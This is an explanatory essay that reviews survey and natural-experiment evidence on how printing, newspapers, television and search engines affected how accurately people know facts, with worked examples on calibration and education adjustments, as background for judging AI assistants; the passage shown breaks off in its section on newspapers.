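# What encyclopedias, broadcasting and search engines did to how accurately people knew things, and what that suggests about AI assistants

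## What it means for a population to know things accurately

Survey researchers, psychologists and economists study public knowledge by asking people factual questions, counting the right answers and, less often, asking people how sure they are. Their results bear on whether printing, broadcasting, encyclopedias, the internet and search engines produced the better-informed public that people expected from each. Many now expect the same of AI assistants, which use a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text) to compose answers to questions in conversation. Whether such expectations are met depends a good deal on what "better informed" means, and people use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

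The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the US unemployment rate every month, so the number is available to anyone. Many people could find it with a few minutes and a phone, but fewer could give it from memory. Everyone who offers an answer also has some degree of confidence in it, which may or may not match the quality of the answer. A technology can change any one of these without changing the others. A new library, for example, changes what is available to a town on the day it opens, but may never change what the townspeople remember.

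*Accuracy* is the share of factual questions that a person or a population answers correctly. *Unaided accuracy* is accuracy when people answer from memory. *Assisted accuracy* is accuracy when they may consult a source such as a book, a search engine or an AI assistant. Assisted accuracy depends on the source and on how hard people try, and a bad enough source can push it below unaided accuracy.

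Political scientists have done much of the measuring, and they mostly measure what people know without looking it up. Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014), in *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge*, use a standard definition of political knowledge as the factual information about politics that people hold in long-term memory. Online quizzes mix this with what people can look up, since respondents regularly search for the answers, as Rapeli notes in *Self assessments of political sophistication*.

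### Ignorance and misperception

*Ignorance* is having no answer, while *misperception* is confidently holding a wrong one. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, explain why the difference matters for a whole population. If ignorant people guess at random, their errors largely cancel out, but misperceptions often lean the same way and so shift the public's average view. The distinction hardly matters on some questions, because a wrong belief, such as thinking that the US Supreme Court has thirteen justices, has few consequences.

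Kuklinski's team asked about 300 Illinois residents six multiple-choice questions about welfare by telephone, and after each one asked how confident they were. Of those who gave an answer, 90% were wrong about welfare's share of the federal budget, and only 3% got more than half of the six facts right. People who were wrong were sometimes more confident than people who were right. Among those who correctly said that 7% of American families were on welfare, 47% felt very or fairly confident, compared with 74% of those who said 25%. The question on the average welfare payment produced the same pattern, but the one on the federal budget did not.

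Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested how firmly people hold such beliefs by asking them the same questions again in a later survey. Those who had claimed to be 100% certain of a right answer still gave it a probability of about 0.95 on average. Those who had claimed to be 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75, so they still leaned toward the falsehood, but less firmly. The same drop appeared with falsehoods that nobody has a political reason to believe, such as that electrons are larger than atoms. Graham thinks most of these people were making "miseducated" guesses, reasoning on the spot from partly relevant information. Graham's earlier *Self-Awareness of Political Knowledge* (2020) found, across 24 factual questions about politics, that the more certain people were, the more often they were right. So the welfare result probably reflects a subject where stereotypes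 suggest a wrong answer, and it shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

Most surveys cannot separate the two conditions. *Decomposing political knowledge* points out that the usual measures record only whether an answer is right, and Schulz and Nakamoto (2025) make the same criticism of health literacy studies in *Understanding health knowledge failures*. Even a "don't know" answer is hard to interpret. Boudreau and Lupia (2011), in *Political Knowledge*, describe an experiment in which Miller and Orr gave 965 undergraduates questions with three options each. Some students saw a version that encouraged "don't know" and others had no such option. The students without the option gave more right answers (70% against 61%) and more wrong ones (29% against 21%). Blind guessing would have added two wrong answers for every right one, so some of the students who would have said "don't know" did know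 something. By contrast, a British telephone experiment by Sturgis and colleagues suggested that people who say "don't know" have little hidden knowledge.

### Measuring confidence

*Calibration* is how well confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. *Overconfidence* is the difference between the two averages, when it is positive:

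overconfidence = mean confidence − mean accuracy

Psychologists have found a lot of overconfidence. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, an early report on this research, says that on moderately difficult questions, people are typically right about 75% of the time when they put their chance of being right at 90%.

An average can hide a good deal, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Calibration error gets round this. Sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy within each band, ignore its sign, and weight it by the band's share of all answers:

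calibration error = the sum, over all bands, of (share of answers in the band) × |mean confidence in the band − accuracy in the band|

Calibration error has to be measured over plenty of answers, since a confidence band with only five will show a gap between confidence and accuracy by luck alone. It also doesn't measure whether people can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Someone who gets 60% of questions right and says "60%" every time has a calibration error of zero but has no idea which answers to check.

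Researchers also ask people to predict their total score, which measures something slightly different. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They found that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. A group can therefore seem less overconfident after some change only because its second test was easier.

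In an invented example, Ana answers ten questions from memory. She is 90% sure of five answers, and three of those are right. She gives each of the other five a 10% chance of being right, and one is. Her mean confidence is 50% and her accuracy is 40%, so her overconfidence is 10 percentage points. Her calibration error is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 points. She then looks up all ten questions on her phone and gets nine right. Finally, she predicts how many of ten new, equally difficult questions she will get right without the phone, and then answers them.

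| Ana's three rounds (invented figures) | Score she expected | Score she got |
|---|---|---|
| Ten questions from memory | 5 | 4 |
| The same ten with a phone | 9 | 9 |
| Ten new questions from memory | 7 | 4 |

With the phone, Ana got nine answers right instead of four. Her score without it has not improved, but her prediction of that score is now off by three questions instead of one. She predicts her score with the phone perfectly.

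People's opinion of their own knowledge does move this easily, at least after a quiz. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023), people rated how knowledgeable they were on a seven-point scale before and after a test. In the first of two experiments, the average rating fell from 4.7 to 4.0 after a hard test and rose from 4.7 to 5.0 after an easy one. Learning can also narrow the gap between confidence and knowledge. Claremont McKenna College reports that, among students taking a semester of civics, those who began with the least knowledge were disproportionately overconfident, and that their knowledge grew more than their confidence over the semester.

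### Opportunity, ability and motivation

The standard account of why some people know more than others goes back to the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter. As Barabas and colleagues define its terms, *opportunity* is the availability and packaging of information, *ability* is the cognitive skills needed to take it in, and *motivation* is the desire to learn. Education predicts political knowledge so strongly because it contributes to all three.

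The opportunity to learn a fact measurably affects whether people know it, but only for some kinds of fact. Barabas's team took 335 knowledge questions from 31 national surveys between 2007 and 2010 and counted the news stories on each topic in the six weeks before the survey. For facts about the people and institutions of government that were less than about 100 days old, moving from the lowest to the highest level of coverage raised the chance of a right answer by 55 percentage points. That estimate is based on 30 questions, and the true figure could plausibly be from 20 to 77 points. For older facts, and for facts about policy of any age, more coverage brought no reliable gain.

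The account also predicts that a technology that only makes facts easier to access will help people more the more they already want to know, until they run out of facts to learn. Suppose that people learn a fact whenever their interest in it exceeds the effort of learning it, and that the effort required is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across all the facts in circulation. Someone whose interest is 0.4 then knows 40% of the facts, and someone whose interest is 0.1 knows 10%. If a new technology halves the effort of learning every fact, the first person will know 80% and the second 20%, so the gap between them doubles from 30 percentage points to 60. A person with no interest gains nothing.

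The model assumes that a technology only makes facts easier to find. Some technologies also change people's interest or ability, by showing them facts they never asked for, explaining things in plainer words, or making a dull subject entertaining. The model also assumes that people remember what they find. If a fact is always a few seconds away, people have less reason to memorise it and may remember where to find it instead (psychologists call this division of labour *transactive memory*). Easier access could then raise assisted accuracy while unaided accuracy stayed flat or even fell.

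### Does it matter what people can recall?

Some scholars, of whom the political scientist Arthur Lupia is the best known, think that unaided accuracy is the wrong thing to worry about. In *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* (2006), Lupia accuses writers on voter competence of judging voters by a self-serving view of what is worth knowing. Boudreau and Lupia define competence as the ability to make the choice one would have made if one knew the relevant facts. By that definition, voters who can't recall those facts can still be competent, since following a party label may lead them to the same choice they would have made after a month of reading.

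They also show how much a score depends on the way researchers ask. When Gibson and Caldeira asked Americans what office William Rehnquist held, 12% said Chief Justice. Another 30% said he was a Supreme Court justice, which the standard scoring of the time marked as wrong. When the survey offered three names and asked which was the Chief Justice, 71% picked Rehnquist. (Blind guessing would get a third of people there, so 71% flatters the public somewhat.)

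The best evidence for Lupia's side is an experiment in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008). Just before the 2004 presidential election, Prior and Lupia put 14 questions to about 1,200 American adults. They randomly gave people either one minute per question or 24 hours for the whole set, and either nothing or a dollar for each right answer. With one minute and no pay, people averaged 4.5 right answers. The dollar raised that to 5.0, so ordinary surveys miss some of what people remember. With a day to look things up, people averaged 5.4 without pay and 5.6 with it.

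Extra time to search helped most among people who were not already keen on politics. With the extra time alone, scores rose from 3.9 to 5.3 among those who followed politics "some of the time", but only from 6.2 to 6.3 among those who followed it most of the time. The survey gave everyone a list of questions and a reason to answer them, which uninterested people lack on a normal day, so this result is weak evidence against the prediction that easy access mainly helps people who are already interested. Even with a full day and payment, the average person got only 40% of the questions right. Prior and Lupia say that skill at looking things up only gives people the potential to make better choices, and that it helps little when a decision has to be quick.

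After hearing Lupia speak, the economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2009) that every serious researcher already knew that quiz answers are neither necessary nor sufficient for competence. Even if he is right, recalled facts may still be useful to people who can look things up, because they have to know enough to notice that they need to look. People rarely check what they are sure of, and Kuklinski and colleagues concluded that the people who most need to correct their beliefs are the least likely to do it.

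Ana got nine answers right with her phone because she checked everything. If she had checked only the five answers she doubted, as most people would, the two wrong answers she was 90% sure of would have stayed wrong, and she could not have scored above eight however good the phone was. Outside a quiz she would do even worse, because nobody would be asking her the questions, and if she had never heard of the estate tax, she would not think to look up who pays it.

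Graham's results weaken this reply a little, since many confident errors are held loosely enough that a prompt might get people to check, but something has to provide that prompt. Lupia is right that a low score on a pop quiz does not show that people will decide badly, which is a good reason to measure assisted accuracy separately. Unaided accuracy is still worth measuring, because what people remember, and how well they judge its accuracy, largely determines when they look things up.

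### What each kind of evidence can show

Repeated surveys put the same questions to new samples of people over the years, so they can show whether unaided accuracy rose or fell while a technology spread. They are weak evidence of what caused the change, because schools, politics and the news were changing at the same time.

A *natural experiment* uses an accident of timing or place, such as when a town first got television, instead of random assignment. It can cover whole populations over long periods, but its results are reliable only if the accident is unrelated to other differences that affect the outcome. If richer towns got television first, a comparison of towns is partly a comparison of incomes. Randomised access avoids this problem because researchers decide by lottery who gets, say, an internet connection. However, such studies usually follow a limited group for a limited time, and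 they cannot show what happens once everybody has the technology. Economists often report the results in standard deviations, where an effect of 0.1 moves the average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

Laboratory studies are better at isolating a mechanism than at showing how much it matters in daily life. For example, they can test whether people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up. Trials of AI assistants measure assisted accuracy directly by comparing people who answer with an assistant to people who use a search engine or their own memory, and a few also test people after taking the assistant away. Audits put questions to the assistants and count the wrong answers. This measures only the source, so drawing conclusions about the public from an audit's error rate also requires evidence on what people ask, whether they believe the answers, and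 whether they check them.

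## The same questions asked across decades

Between 1945 and 1957, while television was still spreading through American homes, Gallup asked national samples factual questions about politics. In 1989 Delli Carpini and Keeter asked 610 adults 14 of the same questions and reported the results in *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics* (1991). On eight of the 14, the share of right answers had risen by between 4 and 15 percentage points. A sample of 610 has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the smallest of these rises may be due to chance, but at first sight the public had become slightly better informed.

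Americans had also spent many more years in education by 1989, and people with more education do better on such questions. When Delli Carpini and Keeter compared people with the same amount of schooling, accuracy had fallen on most of the questions. The public's score seems to have held up more because of longer schooling than because of thirty years of television news.

### News quizzes in 1989 and 2007

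The Pew Research Center made a similar comparison across the next change in media in *What Americans Know* (2007). In February 2007 it telephoned 1,502 adults and asked nine questions that matched, or nearly matched, questions from 1989 and the early 1990s. Since then, 24-hour cable news had become a dominant source and the web had arrived. By 2007, 37% of adults regularly got news from at least one kind of website.

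In 2007, fewer people than in 1989 could name the vice president (69%, down from 74%) or their state's governor (66%, down from 74%), and fewer knew that the US had a trade deficit (68%, down from 81%). More people knew which party controlled the House of Representatives (76%, up from 68%) and that the chief justice was a conservative (37%, up from 30%). Average accuracy on the five questions was 65% in 1989 and 63% in 2007. Pew concluded that the changes in the news had made little difference to what Americans knew about national and international affairs.

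The same question about current affairs can be harder or easier in a different year, because both the answer and the amount of news about it change. In 1989, 14% could identify Tom Foley, a leading House Democrat, while 49% could identify the House speaker Nancy Pelosi in 2007. In 1990, 60% could identify John Poindexter, a former White House aide then on trial over the Iran-contra affair, but only 29% could identify Scooter Libby, another former White House aide on trial, in 2007. Pew attributes much of these differences to press coverage. It also attributes much of the fall in correct answers about the trade deficit to coverage, since the deficit was a bigger story in the late 1980s, when the US was quarrelling with Japan over trade. Barabas and colleagues similarly found that people know recent facts far better when the news has covered them heavily.

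### Holding education constant

Pew also counted how many people in each education group got at least four out of five identical questions right. Its report doesn't give the share of people with some college but no degree, but that must be the remainder after the other two groups.

| Education | Share of adults, 1989 | At least four right, 1989 | Share of adults, 2007 | At least four right, 2007 |
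|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 60% | 41% | 50% | 30% |
| Some college | 23% | 59% | 23% | 51% |
| College graduates | 17% | 80% | 27% | 74% |

Every group did worse in 2007, but the best-scoring group had grown by more than half. To see how much that growth hid, multiply each group's share of the public by its success rate and add up the results. The calculation is this reference's own, from Pew's rounded figures:

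1989: 0.60 × 41 + 0.23 × 59 + 0.17 × 80 = 51.8%

2007: 0.50 × 30 + 0.23 × 51 + 0.27 × 74 = 46.7%

2007, with the education levels of 1989: 0.60 × 30 + 0.23 × 51 + 0.17 × 74 = 42.3%

The method reproduces Pew's published totals of 51% and 47% to within a point. If education levels had not changed, the share getting at least four right would have fallen by about nine and a half points, to 42%, instead of about five, so rising education offset nearly half of the fall.

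The question about the chief justice shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The share who answered correctly rose by seven points overall, but by only three among people with no more than high school, by one among college graduates, and not at all among those in between. If education levels had stayed as they were in 1989, about 33% would have answered correctly in 2007, compared with 31% in 1989 by the same method, so most of the apparent learning came from the increase in graduates.

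The first reason not to make too much of the nine and a half points is that the groups changed. Suppose a town has ten adults who know one, two, three and so on up to ten facts, and only the top two went to college. The graduates average 9.5 facts and the others 4.5. If the next three had also gone but learned nothing there, the graduates would average 8 and the others 3. Both averages would be lower, although nobody would know any less. To the extent that college selects knowledgeable people instead of producing them, the adjustment exaggerates the decline, and the true like-for-like figure probably lies between five points and nine and a half.

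The other reason is that the fall comes largely from one question, about the trade deficit. The five identical questions appear to be the ones listed above, from the vice president to the chief justice. Without the trade deficit question, average accuracy on the other four is about 62% in both years. A decline that depends so much on how often newspapers wrote about Japan is weak evidence that people had become worse at following the news.

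Pew's figures do not support its claim that education gave less of an advantage than it had in 1989. Graduates did worse than earlier graduates had, but their lead over people with no more than a high school education grew from 39 points to 44. Both groups were small, so the five-point increase could easily be chance, though it is in the direction one would expect if easier access to news mostly helped people who already followed it.

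### Science facts

US surveys have asked adults the same textbook science questions since 1992, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. The average score was 59% in 1992 and 62% in 2018, with a peak of 65% in 2012 and 2014, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts* (2020). The questions moved from one survey to another between 2001 and 2006, but the score was 64% both before and after the move.

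An earlier table, the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend factual knowledge of science questions, by respondent characteristic* (2018), divides the scores by education up to 2016:

| Average science score | 1992 | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 59% | 64% | 64% | 63% |
| No high school diploma | 44% | 45% | 43% | 43% |
| High school diploma | 59% | 62% | 63% | 61% |
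| Bachelor's degree | 73% | 80% | 77% | 74% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 80% | 80% | 81% | 75% |

Most education groups ended within a couple of points of where they began. The exception is people with graduate degrees, whose score fell, but they scored 81% as late as 2014 and may have had a bad year in 2016. The public's score rose by four points between 1992 and 2016 while no group's rose by more than two, so most of the gain must have come from people moving into better-educated groups. The scores by age support this. People aged 65 or older went from 47% to 55%, and those aged 55 to 64 went from 53% to 62%, while those aged 35 to 44 stayed at about 65%. Most likely, older generations were being replaced by generations with more schooling.

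Nearly all the improvement happened before 2001. The average did not rise in the years when search engines and smartphones became part of daily life.

Science scores were roughly flat within education groups, while scores on the news quiz fell. The difference makes sense, because someone who learned in 1975 that antibiotics don't kill viruses still has the right answer, but has to learn a new vice president's name every four or eight years. Science scores mostly reflect what schools taught and how much of it people retained, while current affairs scores depend on whether people kept up with the news. Any effect of new media, good or bad, should therefore show up first in the current affairs scores.

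### Respondents who look things up

People can easily look up answers while filling in a web survey, but they have little chance to do so when an interviewer questions them by telephone. Most survey organisations have moved to the web because few people now answer calls from strangers. Scores on a repeated question can therefore rise without anyone having learned anything.

The clearest case is an annual survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asks Americans to name the three branches of their government. In August 2022, 47% of people surveyed by telephone could do so, according to *Americans’ Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022). In the same month, 72% of a web panel the centre surveyed could name all three. In 2023 the centre stopped surveying by telephone and asked people to promise not to look anything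 up, and 66% answered correctly. The centre states in its 2023 report, *Many Don’t Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds*, that this figure cannot fairly be compared with those of earlier years.

| Year | How people answered | Named all three branches |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Telephone | 32% |
| 2021 | Telephone | 56% |
| 2022 | Telephone | 47% |
| 2022 | Web, no promise | 72% |
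| 2023 | Web, with promise | 66% |
| 2024 | Web | 65% |
| 2025 | Web | 70% |
| 2026 | Web | 65% |

*Americans’ Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025) warns against comparing its results with those from 2018, which would suggest that knowledge of the Constitution had more than doubled in seven years. But it treats the rise from 65% to 70% within the web series as real, and connects it with heavy political news coverage in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. A year later the figure was 65% again, a fall that Rozansky (2026), in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*, describes as not statistically significant. The telephone results also fluctuated. The share who could name freedom of religion as a First Amendment right fell from 56% in 2021 to 24% in 2022, and it is hard to believe that so many people forgot it in a year.

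To test how much of the gap between telephone and web results comes from cheating, the centre ran an experiment on 1,004 people, described in *Mode Effects in Online Knowledge Surveys* (2023). It asked a random half of them to promise not to use outside sources, and 99% of those asked agreed. Of those not asked, 72% named all three branches, against 63% of those asked. Both groups also got a "catch question" so obscure that a right answer almost certainly means the person looked it up. It asked for the year in which the Supreme Court decided *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), a case about transporting wild birds between states. Asking for the promise cut right answers to this question from 8% to 3%. When the centre also excluded everyone who got the catch question right or left the survey page, the share of the promise group that named all three branches fell to 60%.

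That is still 13 points above the telephone result, so looking things up explains only about half of the 25-point gap. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment used a different web panel. The web panel that was compared with the telephone sample contained more frequent internet users, but the gap remained when the centre adjusted for that and for age, education and party. The two groups gave much the same answers to opinion questions about the Supreme Court.

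The form of the question probably accounts for some of the rest. People answering on a screen can reread the question and think. Web respondents asked to name First Amendment rights also see five empty boxes, which strongly suggests that there are five rights to find. In 2023, 22% of them named the right to bear arms, which is in the Second Amendment, compared with 9% of telephone respondents the year before. Web respondents give more right answers and more wrong ones, as Miller and Orr's undergraduates did when they had no "don't know" option. Pew found an even larger effect of format in 2007, when 36% of Americans could name the president of Russia from memory but 60% picked Vladimir Putin from a list of names.

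Other surveys put the share of people who look things up at between a tenth and a quarter. *Does It Matter If Respondents Look Up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions* (Style and Jerit, 2020) used a 2018 web survey of 2,500 people by the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic project. The survey included two questions meant to catch people looking up answers, one on *Geer* and one on the year of the treaty by which the US bought Alaska. One in five people got at least one of them right. Asking people not to look up answers cut this from 25% to 15%. Those who looked up answers tended to be better educated and to follow the news more closely. They also seemed keener to look good. Among people who had not voted in 2016, according to official records, 50% of those who looked things up claimed to have voted, against 38% of the others.

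The people who looked things up got an average of 2.6 of the survey's four ordinary knowledge questions right, and the others got 1.6. If they would otherwise have done no better than everyone else, searching raised the whole sample's average score by about five percentage points, as much as Pew's total changed between 1989 and 2007. Searching did not help with the fourth question, which asked which of four federal programmes costs the least, because a search engine gives no quick answer to that, though an AI assistant would.

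Survey researchers can do a good deal to stop this. DeBell found in *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* that strongly worded instructions cut look-ups by about two-thirds. Adding a promise, and a reprimand for anyone caught, reduced the share of respondents who looked up answers to 3%. Asking people to identify a politician from a photograph eliminated look-ups. Asking people afterwards whether they cheated works poorly because many lie. Time limits don't look promising either, since in one study most people who looked up an answer took only 33 to 37 seconds.

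This last point casts some doubt on Prior and Lupia's view that a dollar per right answer, with a one-minute limit, made people try harder to remember. DeBell points out that the dollar might instead have led some people to look up answers quickly. Prior and Lupia may well be right, since the experiment took place in 2004, when searching was slower and phones could not do it, but the same result today would be much weaker evidence for their view.

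### General knowledge and conspiracy theories

Nelson and Narens (1980), in *Norms of 300 General-Information Questions*, tested 270 undergraduates on subjects such as history, sport, geography and literature so that other researchers could choose questions of known difficulty for memory experiments. Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues (2013), in *General knowledge norms*, updated the figures in 2012 because so much had changed. In 1980, 87% of students knew that the Lone Ranger's companion was called Tonto, but few did in 2012. Only 7% of the earlier students knew that Baghdad was the capital of Iraq, and many more knew it in 2012, after two wars there. Recall was lower in 2012 on 139 of the 299 questions compared.

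This long list of losses doesn't show that students had become more ignorant. Nelson and Narens tried to choose timeless facts, but some of them dated anyway. *General knowledge norms: Updated and expanded for German* gives the example of a question about the capital of Czechoslovakia, a country that no longer exists. A list of facts thought worth knowing in 1980 favours the students of 1980, because it can't include facts that became worth knowing later. Sometimes the choice of questions makes this much worse. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, Coane and Umanath (2021) used 70 of the questions, on which average accuracy had fallen from 12% in 1980 to 2% in 2012. They had picked these questions for being difficult, and questions that hardly anyone can answer now will naturally include many whose answers people have forgotten.

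According to Discover's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980 - 2012*, 30% of the later students thought that Baghdad was the capital of Afghanistan. The US had been fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan, so the name was familiar, and many students seem to have linked it to the wrong country. More news about a place can lead to more right answers to one question and more wrong answers to another.

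None of these repeated questions can show whether people became better judges of their own knowledge as media changed. The studies by Nelson and Narens and by Tauber's team come closest, but they measured confidence differently. The 1980 students rated their "feeling of knowing", meaning how likely they were to recognise an answer they couldn't recall, while Tauber's team asked students how sure they were of their answers. Because these ratings concern different tasks, calibration in 1980 can't be compared with calibration in 2012. The Pew and science series count only right answers.

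Repeated questions provide a little more evidence about misperception. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski and colleagues (2022) compared polls taken between seven months and 55 years apart, with data from seven countries. They found little evidence that belief in conspiracy theories had grown, although many people assume that the internet has caused a surge. Graham's results on confident errors suggest that people who agree with a conspiracy theory in a poll may not believe it very firmly, but that was presumably just as true of earlier polls.

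### What a flat line can show

According to the subtitle of Pew's 2007 report, public knowledge was "little changed by news and information revolutions". The figures show that knowledge changed little, but not how the revolutions affected it, because nobody knows what Americans would have known in 2007 without cable television and the web.

A trend combines the effects of everything that changed over the period. Rising education pushed Pew's total up by about four points, and something else pushed it down by about nine. That net loss could come from a single harmful influence or from a mixture. If the web had added five points and the decline of newspapers had taken away fourteen, Pew would have recorded the same result. Averages may also hide people moving in opposite directions. If the half of the public more interested in news gained ten points from having more of it to choose from, and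 the other half lost ten by switching to entertainment, the average would stay flat even though the technology had a large effect on everyone.

The questions also cover very little of what people might learn. Someone who spent the 1990s and 2000s reading about her own illness online could have learned a great deal that a quiz about governors and vice presidents wouldn't measure. Two polls of about 1,500 people each can't reliably detect a change of less than about four points, though a change of that size would be a respectable effect for any one technology.

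Flat scores are evidence against very large effects. A 1992 prediction that home internet access would raise the average science score from 59% to 80% would have been wrong, unless some other influence lowered scores by almost as much, and there is no obvious candidate. A modest gain or a modest loss would fit these series equally well, and natural experiments and randomised access are better at telling the two apart. Researchers have also compared users of different media at a single point in time, in 18 countries. This avoids the problem of changing times, but people choose their media, so the groups may differ in other ways.

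Search engines pose a more basic problem because these surveys measure unaided accuracy. Researchers use promises, photographs and catch questions to keep respondents from looking up answers online. The scores show that the web has not made people better at answering, which is unsurprising because a search engine mainly helps people find answers they don't remember.

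## Printing, newspapers, radio and television

Two invented towns show how a natural experiment can separate the effect of television from everything else that changed in the 1950s. Ashby got its first station in 1948 and Barton in 1954, and in 1965 schoolchildren in both towns took the same test. Ashby's twelfth graders, aged 17 or 18, had television before they started school, but Barton's did not. The sixth graders had it in both towns. Suppose Ashby's sixth graders beat Barton's by three points and its twelfth graders by four. Ashby may be richer or have better schools, but those advantages should help both age groups equally. The extra point among the older children is the estimated effect of early television.

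Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that, without television, Ashby's lead would have been the same in both age groups. If Barton improved its primary schools in 1960, its younger children would catch up for a reason unrelated to broadcasting, and the estimate would be wrong. The method also misses any effect television had on the whole country at once, because it would affect both towns equally. Other natural experiments, which use the sudden loss of a medium or a conveniently placed border, need a similar assumption.

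### Printing

Nobody surveyed the public in 1500, so researchers who study printing rely on traces such as court records. *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) uses these records to examine whether a printed book helped to spread a false belief. Europeans had believed in witchcraft for centuries, but the authorities rarely prosecuted it for most of the Middle Ages. In the fifteenth century, some theologians began to argue that witches made pacts with the devil and conspired against Christian society. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a friar and inquisitor, published *Malleus maleficarum*, which combined this theory with instructions for interrogating and convicting witches. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000.

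Printers in nine cities brought out 28 editions of Kramer's book, when most books of the period had only one. It came with a papal bull, an imperial decree and endorsements from Cologne's theology faculty, which made it look trustworthy.

Doten-Snitker's team recorded when, if ever, each of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held its first witch trial. About a quarter held one. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued about three editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years, rather than the average of one. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 73%.

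This is weaker evidence than the comparison of Ashby and Barton would be. The number of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the estimate comes from comparing years with many recent editions to years with few. A general rise in the fear of witches could have caused both the editions and the trials. Distance from the presses does vary between cities, but it had no detectable effect. The researchers point out that only five of the nine printing cities held any trials, and that three of those held none after 1489, so printers were probably not responding to local demand. Printers could still have been responding to demand from elsewhere.

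Historical records make the link more believable. Nuremberg's city council consulted the book in 1489 when weighing charges of witchcraft, and the authorities in Trier used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. Printing probably helped spread the belief, though nobody can say by how much. Recent trials in nearby cities predicted a city's first trial much better than recent editions did, so magistrates seem to have learned from each other as well as from books. The records cover only what officials did, so they don't show how many townspeople believed in a satanic conspiracy.

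The ages that people gave to officials are some of the surviving evidence of what ordinary people knew. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so old records contain too many people aged 30, 35 and 40. Historians call this *age heaping*. If everyone knew their age, about 20% would report one ending in 0 or 5. If 40% do, about a quarter of people must be rounding, because that 25% plus a fifth of the remaining 75% makes 40%.

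*Quantifying Quantitative Literacy* (A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen, 2009) compared age heaping, the tendency to round ages to numbers ending in 0 or 5, across many countries and centuries. It found that places with less heaping also had higher literacy, and that Western Europe had reached high levels of numeracy by 1600, long before mass schooling. Europe had had printed books for about 150 years by then, but printing may not explain the improvement. People seldom learn their own age from a book, and growing trade or better record-keeping could also have given them reasons to know it. A proper test would compare towns that got presses at different times. Without one, age heaping is good evidence that people became more accurate about a simple fact, but not that printing was the cause.

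### Newspapers

In May 1992 delivery drivers for Pittsburgh's newspapers went on strike, leaving the city without a major local paper through that year's presidential election and until the following January. Mondak (1995), in *Newspapers and Political Awareness*, compared its voters with those of Cleveland, a similar city 130 miles away whose papers kept publishing. After the election he surveyed 635 voters in the two areas by telephone, asking 17 questions about national and international affairs that covered current events, the campaign and the candidates' policies.

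Voters in Cleveland and Pittsburgh did about equally well, with no statistically significant gap on any question. Cleveland's *Plain Dealer* had run a special series on the candidates' positions, yet its readers did better than Pittsburgh's voters on only three of the six policy questions. Mondak went too far in calling the evidence "shattering for any theory of print superiority". With roughly 300 people in each city, a gap on a single question had to reach about eight points to be statistically significant. Many Pittsburgh voters also replaced the missing papers with television, radio, and national newspapers and magazines. The strike therefore shows that people could do without a local paper for facts that every other outlet was carrying, at least for eight months.

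Newspapers matter more when no other outlet carries the facts. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, studied what Americans know about their member of the House of Representatives, whom local papers cover far more than local television does. A paper writes more about a representative if more of its readers live in that representative's district. Newspaper markets form around cities, while states draw district borders for quite different reasons, so the match between them is largely accidental. Snyder and Strömberg measured it for each county and district:

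congruence = the sum, over all newspapers sold in the county, of (the paper's share of the county's newspaper sales) × (the share of the paper's readers who live in the district)

About 93% of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived in one Missouri district, but only 18% of the *Kansas City Star*'s did. A county where the first paper made three quarters of the sales and the second made the rest would score 0.74, the average of those two shares weighted by sales (0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.18). A paper whose readers all live in a district prints about 50 more articles a year about the district's representative than a paper with hardly any readers there.

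Snyder and Strömberg compared this measure with people's answers to national election surveys from the 1980s to 2004. The table gives their estimates after adjusting for factors such as education, income and age. The effect is the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct answers as congruence goes from 0 to 1, and the range shows roughly how much the estimate could vary by chance.

| Question | Answered correctly | Effect of congruence | Plausible range |
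|---|---|---|---|
| Name a House candidate from memory | 31% | +35 | +21 to +49 |
| Pick the sitting representative from a list | 92% | +8 | −2 to +18 |
| Name a US senator | 46% | +4 | −23 to +31 |
| Which party controlled the House | 56% | 0 | −10 to +10 |
| Which party controlled the Senate | 50% | +2 | −10 to +14 |

The last three rows are a check on the method. A good match between papers and districts should not improve people's knowledge of senators or party control. If it seemed to, the probable reason would be that people in the well-matched counties were more interested in politics. The estimates are close to zero, although the one for senators is too imprecise to be much use.

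In a stricter test, Snyder and Strömberg looked only at counties whose match changed because states had redrawn the district borders. Comparing each county with itself in this way, they still found a 27-point effect on whether people could name a candidate. That is the effect of going from a match of 0 to 1, which is an extreme change. By the same estimate, a more typical difference between places, one standard deviation, corresponds to an effect of about eight points.

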